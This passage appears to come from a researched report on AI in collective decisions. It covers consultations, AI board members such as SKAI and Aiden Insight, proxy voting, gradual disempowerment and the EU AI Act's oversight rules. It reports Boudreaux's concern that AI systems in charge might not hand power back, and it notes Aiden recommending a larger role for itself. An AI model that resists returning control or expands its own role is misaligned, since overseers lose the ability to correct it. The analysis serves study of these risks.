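Polis, the platform behind the Finnish consultation mentioned earlier, gives participants more say over the options. They write short statements and vote on one another's. The software then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support across the groups. The Taiwanese project vTaiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. The government later adopted rules that reflected some of the points participants agreed on, although it was not obliged to.

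Early in 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the area's future. They cast about a million votes on roughly 4,000 statements, and an AI tool then helped to summarise the results. The average participant voted on about 125 statements, or around 3% of the total. Anyone could add an idea, which is an improvement on a fixed shortlist, but the organisers' moderation and the software's choice of which statements to show still affected which ideas found supporters. A search for agreement also favours ideas that nobody minds, such as better pavements, over ones that some people badly need and others oppose.

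In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system. Legally, Diella therefore looked more like a tool of the prime minister than a minister who could be held to account. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and predicted that it would not reduce corruption.

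Rama's promise and the opposition's reply are both predictions. Diella's title shows very little about who decides, but researchers could test both predictions against tender records if the records showed which bids Diella had assessed, how often officials overruled it and whether the winning bids differed from those of earlier years.

### From pilots to routine use

The British cases are not typical. Most of the 50 uses of AI in participation that the OECD studied were local, and the consultations and assemblies around them were often one-off events with no fixed place in government. The OECD warns that officials who lack technical skills are less likely to notice wrong results and more likely to buy a tool that they later find hard to replace. A small town that buys summarising software will not have 125 people to check it. An accurate summary is also not enough if the contributions are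 fake, and the OECD notes that AI makes it easier to flood a consultation with misleading ones.

Human checking may also decrease in Britain. In the press release on the Scottish pilot, the UK government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they would still use a dashboard to review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses. In its record, DSIT acknowledges a legal concern about how to use AI while making sure that officials properly read and consider all responses. Supporters can fairly reply that CAT processes every response, which human analysts did not always do. That leaves open whether a person has considered a response that only software has read. DSIT's record also describes no way to appeal against Consult's output, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions. The carer would have to complain to the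 department, and she is unlikely to know that she has a reason to.

The published evaluations compare AI labels with human labels, so they can't show whether the public gained or lost influence. A better test would give the same responses to two teams, one using AI and the other using the old method with its usual budget. The organisers would plant a few rare but important points among the responses, such as the carer's, and check which team's report mentioned them. They would then give each report to a separate group of policy officials and compare how the two groups revised the same draft policy. If neither report mentioned the carer's point, AI would not have left her worse off, but she would still have had no influence. If only the AI team's report mentioned it, she would have been better off with AI than with the old method.

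## AI in company boards and shareholder votes

A company's board is small, meets in private and makes decisions that bind the company, so one AI system could have more influence there than in a public consultation. Directors may use AI to summarize their board papers, an AI system may attend meetings as an observer or adviser, or, most rarely, the board may say that an AI system holds a vote. AI in shareholder voting gets less attention, but it may matter more than an AI system's seat on any single board, because one system can advise on votes at thousands of companies.

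### Directors and their papers

For now, AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes, according to Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes her and describes some bolder uses. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks AI to argue against every deal. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. In April 2026 Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of large London-listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Executives and directors reportedly use it for tasks including agenda planning, which could give the system some control over the agenda even though it has no seat on the board.

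The available survey figures come from firms that sell services to companies. Board Intelligence, which makes AI software for boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. It reports that 49% of directors say their board is reviewing which decisions people should keep making. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, found in July 2026 that nearly half of public companies had not yet formally enabled or standardised AI in board work. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) reports that most had no AI policy specific to the board.

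Neither survey figure shows how many directors use AI. A board without an AI policy might have no directors who use it, or several who each paste confidential papers into a different chatbot.

### Whether AI frees a board from management's account

Jørgensen, who works for Board Intelligence, argues that AI can make boards less dependent on executives. Directors work part-time and rely heavily on what management presents. If AI gives them the kind of analysis that only management used to have, they can spend less of each meeting receiving information and more of it challenging what they hear.

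Suppose executives want to buy a factory and send the directors a 300-page pack. A forecast on page 12 has output growing by 10% a year, but a table on page 240 shows that the factory already runs at 97% of capacity. An AI system might well find this conflict, which a director with two hours to prepare could easily miss. But if the executives left out an engineer's report on cracked foundations, an AI summary of the pack will leave it out too. The director will understand management's account better but depend on it just as much.

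To reduce that dependence, the system needs information that management did not select, such as competitors' filings or the company's own raw records. The raw records would probably help most, but executives usually control the databases that hold them.

Executives can use AI as well. Some are experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions, according to the head of Diligent, another company that makes software for boards. An executive who can predict each director's objections can answer them in the board pack and include little else. Since executives work for the company full time, they might gain more from AI than directors do.

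Jørgensen's claim is therefore more convincing for contradictions than for omissions. AI can still help with omissions by suggesting questions. McEnteggart describes a director who has started asking questions they would never have thought to ask, and executives would find it hard to avoid a direct question about the foundations. But if every director gets questions from the same assistant, they may all overlook the same things, much as people in the experiments on deference trusted advisers that agreed.

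### An observer in Abu Dhabi

International Holding Company (IHC), a listed investment group in Abu Dhabi, announced an AI system called Aiden Insight in February 2024 and made it a non-voting observer on its board (IHC, 2024). IHC's *Corporate Governance Report* for that year lists five directors, all human. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) nevertheless described Aiden Insight as an AI member of the board.

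The evidence of Aiden's influence comes from IHC itself. After Aiden's first meeting, in May 2024, the company said that Aiden's analysis had enabled the board to make well-informed decisions. Aletihad's *IHC’s Aiden Insight sets new benchmark for integration of AI* (2024) reported this claim but did not identify any decision that Aiden had changed.

A year later, IHC (2025) published some recommendations from a second version of Aiden. These were better tax planning, disciplined capital allocation, a stronger focus on information technology and AI, and the use of Aiden's insights throughout IHC's governance. This advice may be sound, but it is so general that the board could accept all of it without changing any decisions. The last recommendation would also give Aiden a larger role, and a human consultant who recommended more work for his own firm would be expected to declare an interest.

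Aiden's origins are another reason to doubt its independence. The technology company G42 built the first version with Microsoft, and IHC's chairman also chairs G42. Directors who want to challenge the chairman might prefer a different adviser, though these ties don't show that Aiden's advice is slanted.

### Two systems said to vote

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced in 2014 that a program called VITAL would be the sixth member of its board. VITAL analysed data on life-science companies and would vote on whether to invest in them, according to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*. A representative said the firm wanted to draw attention to developing VITAL as an independent decision-maker. Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* suggested that the appointment was a bid for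 media attention.

A sixth vote could have mattered in a close decision. If the five people favoured an investment by three to two and VITAL sided with the two, the vote would be tied and the investment would fail unless someone had a casting vote. VITAL could therefore block an investment that most of the people wanted, but could not force through one that most of them opposed. Reports from the launch cannot show whether this ever happened. Such a vote also does not make a program a director in law, since the people on a board can agree among themselves to count its output.

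More is known about SKAI, the system on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI on 26 September 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. A human member had left the day before, so the board still had seven members, six of them human. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights.

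SKAI's legal status is doubtful because Kazakh company law allows only a natural person to be a director. The fund replied to critics that a special law lets its shareholder elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that this law covers who elects directors but not who is eligible. The financial regulator also considers the appointment unlawful. It told an association of minority shareholders that the natural-person rule applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones, as reported in TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. SKAI has nevertheless stayed on the board. A draft listing document for Kazakhstan's national railway company, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes it as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

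SKAI's participation also raises practical problems. For 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, members voted by absentee ballot instead of gathering. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether it would count towards the quorum. Someone also has to upload SKAI's documents and configure its participation, and a court might regard that person as exercising a director's powers, which directors may not delegate. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to consider getting written assurances that they will be compensated if a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

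SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. In January 2026 the fund's head of digitalisation said that SKAI gave an opinion on each item and had voted for practically all of them, as had the other members (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). The board decides by simple majority, so with six people voting, SKAI could change a result only if they split three to three. His account suggests that such a split rarely or never happened.

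SKAI may still have influenced members through its opinions, but the public record of its first meeting does not show that it did. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75%. After the meeting, the fund's managers were told to support domestic producers more. But the prime minister, who chairs the board, had already stressed his earlier directives on this, so the instructions might have been the same without SKAI.

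The claim of independence is also weak. SKAI runs on a language model owned by a government ministry, and the government is the shareholder that elected it. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of a later sustainability report, lists eight board members, including SKAI, but counts only four as independent, all of them human.

Samruk-Kazyna also plans to combine its AI assistants for finance, procurement, risk and other work into a single SKAI assistant, according to its annual report, *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*. If the board's digital member shares data or software with the assistants that prepare management's figures, it may repeat their mistakes instead of catching them.

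### What the law asks of directors

Directors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors may rely on reports from officers, employees, board committees and outside experts whom they reasonably believe to be reliable and competent. A law firm's article on Mondaq explains that AI does not fit this rule, because it is not a person who can exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility. Directors therefore have to rely on the people who use the AI and check its output.

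If the finance chief in the factory example used AI to value the business, tested the valuation's assumptions and presented the result as her own recommendation, the directors could probably rely on her. A director who asked a chatbot for a valuation the night before the meeting and based their vote on it would have no accountable person to rely on.

Delaware's business judgment rule generally stops courts from second-guessing directors' decisions, but it protects only directors who took reasonable care to inform themselves. Courts have often held directors liable because a decision was uninformed rather than because it turned out badly. This requirement comes closer than the data protection rules to testing whether participation in a collective decision was substantive. But courts apply it only if somebody sues, and the minutes may not show who read the papers and who read a summary.

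Jørgensen suggests that AI may also raise the standard of care. If a common AI tool would have spotted the factory's capacity problem, a court might one day ask why the directors did not use it. Directors could then be at fault for relying on AI too much or too little.

### Li's artificial fiduciaries

Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) proposes changing the law so that an AI system could serve as an independent director. According to Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors* (2026), Li thinks this could help with familiar weaknesses of human boards, including doubtful independence and uneven quality. The system would be "between a human fiduciary and a tool" (a fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another's interest). AI directors would always be in the minority.

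Company statutes would have to stop requiring directors to be natural persons before an AI could serve as one. Li also proposes that the statutes set a minimum number of human directors, set rules on AI directors' terms and voting rights, and let shareholders sue an AI director. An AI director's advice and decisions would have to meet established standards of care, and the people who code and train it would have to be impartial and use varied data.

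These safeguards would limit an AI director's votes more effectively than its influence. On a board of nine with two AI directors, the seven people could always outvote them. But if three of the seven usually deferred to the AI directors, those five would usually form a majority. Li recognises that people might give AI directors too much weight, and suggests technologies and practices to reduce this and other risks. The right to sue would also be of limited use, because an AI system has no money of its own. Shareholders would recover something only if an insurer or the supplier had agreed to pay.

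Li suggests training the system on past decision-making scenarios, but it could then pick up the habits of past boards that it was supposed to correct.

Heminway is not persuaded enough to raise the idea with the boards she advises. She also asks how different Li's AI directors would be from the public AI tools that human directors already rely on. One advantage of Li's proposal is that shareholders would know an AI director existed and could ask how it worked, whereas they are unlikely to find out which chatbot a human director consulted before a vote.

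Delaware has announced plans for legislation that would go further than Li, creating a kind of company that AI would direct instead of people.

### Three thousand shareholder meetings

Shareholders elect directors and vote on other proposals, but many people own shares only through a fund. The investment manager that runs the fund usually votes on their behalf. A large manager votes at thousands of meetings a year, and most large managers have paid proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, to study the proposals and recommend how to vote.

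In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, said it would stop using proxy advisers for its US votes. It replaced them with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proxy IQ will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers. The bank described itself as the first major investment firm to make this change. Critics had long complained that proxy advisers had too much power over votes (Hinks, *JPMorgan ditches proxy advisers in the US*, 2026). Some conservatives and business leaders also thought the advisers overemphasised climate and social issues (Reuters, *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, 2026).

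Torrenzano (2026) writes in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that the bank will now rely "solely" on its AI platform. "Solely" is too strong if, as The Daily Upside describes, portfolio managers still decide how to vote and use Proxy IQ's data as a guide. But they may not have time to examine many of its recommendations. If each of 3,000 meetings had ten items, five minutes per item would take 2,500 hours, and most large US companies hold their annual meetings in the same few months of spring. Portfolio managers would probably concentrate on the contested votes and accept the other recommendations.

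One recommendation can affect many companies, whereas SKAI has one vote on one board. Suppose a manager owns 4% of the shares in each of 3,000 companies, every share votes, and the manager, on its AI system's recommendation, starts voting against a type of proposal it used to support. Such proposals will now fail wherever they would have passed with more than 50% but no more than 54% of the vote. If one company in fifty has a vote that close, the change reverses 60 results. Each of these companies would see only an ordinary close vote and have no reason to suspect a pattern.

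The example probably overstates the practical effect, because many US shareholder proposals are only advisory and a manager could have made the same change without AI. Proxy advisers also apply general policies to thousands of companies on behalf of many clients. If ten managers left ISS and each built a system that reached its own conclusions, a mistake in one system would affect only one manager's votes, and power over shareholder votes would be less concentrated.

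But if the ten systems ran on the same language model with similar instructions, the managers might still vote alike, just as a hundred town clerks using the same AI system might all leave the repair workshop off the ballot. Companies would then find it harder to see why, because they would have no common adviser to question.

US funds must publish their votes each year, so researchers can check whether JPMorgan's votes changed after the switch and whether its funds now disagree with one another less often. The published votes do not include Proxy IQ's recommendations, so researchers would need the bank's internal records to find out how often portfolio managers overrule the system.

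## Why delegated decisions become hard to take back

If Proxy IQ gives poor advice, JPMorgan can go back to paying proxy advisers, because ISS and Glass Lewis are still in business. If every large investor had built its own system and the advisers had closed, the bank would still have the right to change its mind, but it would have no adviser to hire. A group's ability to take back a decision therefore depends partly on whether the alternatives remain available while an AI system does the work.

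### Temporary, costly and permanent

Suppose a town's housing committee lets an AI system rank applicants for council flats. For the first few months, the committee could reverse this in an afternoon, because the officer who used to do the ranking still works down the corridor and could take the job back.

Six years later she has retired, the records are in the supplier's format, and easy online forms have raised applications from 2,000 a year to 6,000. At half an hour each, ranking them by hand would take 3,000 hours a year, up from 1,000. The committee can still drop the system, but it would first have to hire and train about two people. That makes the reversal costly, but the loss of the human role would be permanent only if nobody could restore it at a price people could realistically afford.

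*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The housing committee may no longer be able to rank applicants itself but can still decide that families with children come first. The committee would lose more control if it could not change that priority later, even though it had chosen the priority freely. People can also lose control without an AI system gaining any, since disruption alone may be enough.

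On this account, the loss would be permanent only if the institutions above the housing committee also failed to reverse it. A council, a court or a parliament could order and pay for a change that the committee could not manage.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many levels could fail together. Their argument has six steps:

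1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
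5. Problems spread between systems, for example when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
6. If enough of this happens together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

Nothing in these steps requires an AI system to seek power, or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Delegated decisions can become hard to take back when an institution no longer needs the work of the people who object. For example, a town library might have 40 volunteers who each work three hours a week. When the council proposes to close the library on Saturdays, the volunteers object, and the council negotiates because replacing their 120 hours with staff at £15 an hour would cost £1,800 a week. Later, an AI system takes over the volunteers' work. They keep their seats on the library's advisory panel and can still object, but the council no longer loses anything if they walk out.

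Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to states. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff government offices and mostly obey the law without being forced. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for administration and security would depend much less on its citizens. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

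Governments and companies would have reasons to let AI replace people. A state that kept people in every role might fall behind its rivals, and a company that did so might lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect those that resist to lose out to competitors that adopt AI.

One objection is that institutions restrain one another, so a government can correct an economy that stops serving people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this correction may only move the problem. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income, people are protected from the market but depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. They identify a risk in the remedy but don't show that it is worse than having no income.

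### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues admit that people have never seen large institutions run without human participation, so they use "rentier states" as a partial example. These states live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Their governments can spend on the army and powerful families without taxing the public much, so citizens have less reason and less leverage to demand a say.

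Political scientists disagree about how well this describes oil states. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that resource revenue promotes dictatorship in the long run. Norway was a democracy well before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. It still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work.

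The comparison therefore makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it usually prevails. Norway's history suggests that institutions can survive oil money if they are strong before it arrives. But even the richest oil state needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries, so no oil state shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

### Danaher on decisions nobody can follow

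The philosopher John Danaher had raised a related worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He used "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He held that a public decision procedure is legitimate partly because the people subject to it can participate in it and understand it. An algorithm could produce better results than any human committee but use a method that nobody can follow.

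Danaher built on David Estlund's argument that experts' greater knowledge does not by itself give them the right to rule. Danaher considered two responses to algocracy. People could resist it and give up some of its benefits, or accommodate it, for instance by adding human review or using technology to improve their own understanding. He doubted that either would fully solve the problem.

The better an AI system performs on outcomes everyone can count, the harder it becomes to argue for taking back control, a difficulty that Kulveit and colleagues' account of incentives does not cover. Suppose a system dispatches a city's ambulances and saves 20 more lives a year than the old method did. A councillor who wanted people to make these decisions again, so that residents could understand and debate them, would have to defend 20 more deaths a year. This would be true even if the system also settled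 questions that residents had never discussed, such as how long rural patients should wait.

### From convenience to lock-in

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not recover lost agency. AI systems in charge would have to hand power back, and might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And AI might be part of so many decision structures that removing it would be very costly and complex. He is describing a hypothetical end state and does not test these reasons. But the concerns about skill and cost could apply to a single housing committee long before any AI system could refuse to hand power back.

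In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes the loss of skill as a cycle. ("Post-AGI" means after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower dangers. Sahoo expects AI-run information systems to worsen it by promoting whatever holds attention.

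Suppose a health ministry employs ten analysts to look for risks years ahead. Each new scare pulls some of them into emergency work, and the best ones leave because they never get to finish anything. The ministry then relies more on AI forecasts and has fewer people who can tell whether the forecasts are wrong. Ministers still sign the budget, but the AI system keeps pursuing goals that officials wrote into it years earlier, although the public's values have changed.

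In Sahoo's simulation of this process, human capacity fell below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and within 25 to 35 years with measures such as ways to challenge decisions. These figures come from equations that Sahoo chose, with no data from real institutions, and the model has a built-in threshold below which recovery is infeasible, so they are not forecasts. Governments sometimes rebuild expertise after a disaster or a scandal. How often they do so, and how much they lose in the meantime, would matter more than the simulated dates.

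### Whether people lose the skill

Medicine provides some of the most direct evidence on lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI before the change with examinations done without AI after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

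The speed of the apparent decline is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the study covered only about three months on each side of the change. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so patients examined without AI after the change may have differed from earlier ones, and the doctors' workload may have changed too. The estimate is also imprecise, and the fall could be anywhere from about 2 to about 10 percentage points.

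The study also did not test whether the doctors regained their skill after practising without AI for a while. If a month's practice would restore it, the loss would slow a return to unaided work but not prevent it.

Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from weighing forty proposals or noticing that nobody has asked who will pay. Committees may lose those abilities more slowly, or lose them through staff turnover. If a fifth of a council's staff leave each year, only about a quarter of the original staff remain after six years, and the newer staff never learned to rank housing applications by hand.

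### Whether people can leave the supplier

Dependence on suppliers is better documented, though mostly for ordinary software. In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished an inquiry into cloud computing, the rented servers on which many organisations run their software. It found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Some who stayed were surely satisfied, but the regulator also found technical and commercial barriers to leaving.

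The British Post Office became so dependent on its branch accounting system, Horizon, that it struggled to replace it. Fujitsu supplied the system, which went into use in 1999. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that Horizon reported. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system could have caused such shortfalls. The Post Office had the legal right to stop using Horizon, and strong reasons to, but it was still running a later version in 2025 because thousands of branches needed a working till every morning and the replacement was late.

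Other public bodies do leave their suppliers. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein announced in 2024 that it would move about 30,000 computers from Microsoft's software to open-source alternatives. It had other programs ready to do the same job, several years to make the change, and political support. AI services may be easier to replace than Horizon if a committee can send the same documents to a different model, but harder if years of decisions, staff habits and links to other databases have built up around one supplier's product.

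### Systems that governments withdrew

Governments have also stopped using automated systems altogether. The four in the table were much simpler than current AI.

| System | Period of use | What ended it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-grading algorithm, England | Four days after results came out in August 2020 | Public protest | Students got their teachers' grades, or the algorithm's if higher |
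| Visa "streaming" tool, UK | 2015 to August 2020 | A legal challenge | The Home Office suspended the tool and promised a redesign |
| SyRI, a Dutch tool for flagging possible welfare fraud | 2014 to February 2020 | A court ruling | The government did not appeal |
| "Robodebt", Australian welfare debt calculation | 2016 to November 2019 | Legal challenges | The government promised A$721 million in refunds on 470,000 debts |

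Ministers could drop the exam algorithm quickly because teachers had submitted their own grades before it ran. Without those grades, dropping it would have left students with no results to show universities. The four-day delay was still disruptive, because universities had already given away places based on the first results.

Robodebt shows the difference between taking back a role and undoing the decisions made in it. Once officials decided to stop using averaged incomes to calculate debts, they could do so fairly quickly. Finding and repaying the people who had paid money they did not owe took much longer and cost far more. A refund could not reverse some losses, such as years of anxiety over a false debt.

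These cases are evidence that automation in government can still be reversed. In all four, people outside the system still had enough skill, money and legal standing to challenge it. But the cases are unusual because each system visibly affected identifiable people. A student knows that her grade is lower than she expected and can go to a journalist or a lawyer. The residents who wanted a repair workshop never learned that a ranking had removed it from the ballot, so they had nothing to complain about. A system that narrows a committee's options without anyone noticing might last much longer than Robodebt, even if it is no better.

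The four systems can't be used to test Boudreaux's concern that AI would have to yield power, because they calculated grades, debts and risk scores and could do nothing to stay in use.

### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and may then revise their answers. There were 214 people who completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

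One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, which may leave people disempowered or mentally weaker. Of the 272 experts, 127 said they had expertise in it. It was not among the five risks that experts judged most severe over the next five years, so its average score was at most 3.44 out of 5, the score of the fifth risk on a scale starting at 1.

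On average, the experts still gave each of the 24 risks, including this one, more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. A closely related risk, the concentration of power among those who own AI, did make the top five, with an 18% chance of catastrophe if current practices continue. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

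Experts who commented in writing on loss of agency disagreed about who should act. One put most of the responsibility on users, and estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe under current practices and 5% with precautions. Another put it on developers, whose design choices come before anyone else's. A third feared that people would come to depend on huge numbers of interacting AI agents and be unable to switch them off to find a fault.

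Expert judgement is useful for showing what informed people worry about and why, but it is much less reliable for estimating how likely an unprecedented event is. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The study's severity scale also fits this risk poorly. "Catastrophic" meant harm such as more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are easier to picture for security disasters than for gradual social change. A slow loss of influence might do most of its damage after 2030. The panel also rated the severity of each harm without separately rating whether people could reverse it.

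### Authority that people still hold

The simplest objection is that people keep the legal authority to take decisions back. A parliament can ban a system, a court can quash its decisions and a council can cancel the contract. The four withdrawn systems show that this authority can work in practice. But it may not be enough without a substitute, which the Post Office lacked for Horizon. Kulveit and colleagues also question whether governments will still want to use such powers in the future. A government that no longer needed its citizens could lawfully restore their influence but would have less reason to.

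Another objection is that societies have delegated decisions to officials for centuries and have often taken them back. In 1938 the United States gave a federal board power over airlines' routes and fares. Even after forty years of reliance on experts and an established bureaucracy, Congress voted in 1978 to phase out those controls, and the board closed at the start of 1985.

The example is encouraging, but most of the board's work stopped because airlines could set their own fares. Somebody still has to rank housing applicants after a committee drops its AI system. Bringing an outsourced service back in-house is a closer comparison. A council that takes back its refuse collection can often hire the contractor's drivers, who know the routes, but there are no experienced staff to hire from the supplier when it drops an AI system.

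Perhaps the most hopeful objection is that well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people want) would protect human choice. It could warn the housing committee that nobody had questioned the AI's rankings for a year, or present the strongest case against its own advice. It would also hand back power when asked, which would answer one of Boudreaux's concerns.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system could do exactly what its user wants while society drifts toward an outcome few people would have chosen. For example, a thousand companies might each have an obedient AI system that replaces staff and lobbies for lower taxes. This is a serious reply, but it assumes the systems serve narrow goals. People might also use AI to notice the drift and negotiate with one another about stopping it.

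Taking decisions back from an AI system would require work even if the system cooperated. The housing committee would still have 6,000 applications and no trained officers. The system could help train officers if the committee started before it needed them.

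## Rules and designs that keep decisions human and reversible

A law could require the housing committee to keep a person in charge of its rankings. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known rule of this kind. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it covers few of the collective decisions described so far. Where it applies, it does more to protect people's power to overrule a system than their ability to manage without one.

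### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in 2026, sets out the duty. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
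- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that human control be possible. It doesn't require a person to decide each case, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR restricts some decisions that a computer makes alone. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

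Article 14's provision for reversal is also narrow. A housing officer could reverse one applicant's ranking, or decide not to use the system for that applicant. But the article doesn't require the council to keep enough trained staff to handle all 6,000 applicants without the system. If it didn't have them, pressing the stop button would halt the rankings and applications would pile up.

### Later dates and missing standards

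The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system in use before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A stricter rule applies to systems meant for public authorities.

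One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Suppliers who follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how AI suppliers manage quality, and were still working on the others.

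### Whether shortlists and summaries count as high-risk

Most AI tools that shortlist options or summarise consultations probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the Act's list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. Apart from uses in courts and dispute resolution, the only use listed under the heading for "democratic processes" is point 8(b), which covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes systems whose output people do not see directly, such as campaign-planning software.

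A tool that groups consultation responses, an AI facilitator in a citizens' assembly and the clerk's shortlist for the bequest are all unrelated to elections or referendums. A harder case would be a council that used AI to choose which three options appeared on a local referendum ballot. The draft covers local referendums, and the Commission accepts that a system can influence an outcome at stages other than voting, such as when constituency boundaries are redrawn. But the supplier would have to intend the system to influence the result, and most suppliers would presumably describe it as a sorting tool.

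The test depends on what the supplier intends, and the European Commission calls the system's actual effect "immaterial". A chatbot built to sway voters is therefore high-risk even if it persuades nobody, while unintended steering doesn't count. The facilitators that shifted money away from the Global Fund for Women had instructions not to introduce their own ideas, so they would not be high-risk under this test even if the charity vote had been a referendum.

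The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) repeats an earlier criticism that requiring intention makes almost any application hard to classify as high-risk. The organisation still welcomes the draft guidelines, which include voting advice apps and chatbots that campaign for a candidate. It wants a clearer rule for general-purpose chatbots, which seem to count as high-risk if they lack safeguards against influencing elections. It expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

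The European Commission is stricter about courts. Its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a tool that transcribes hearings, which is not high-risk. That could change if an AI system then summarised or selected the key arguments for a judge. No high-risk rule applies to a minister's use of an AI summary of 50,000 consultation responses, although the help is much the same.

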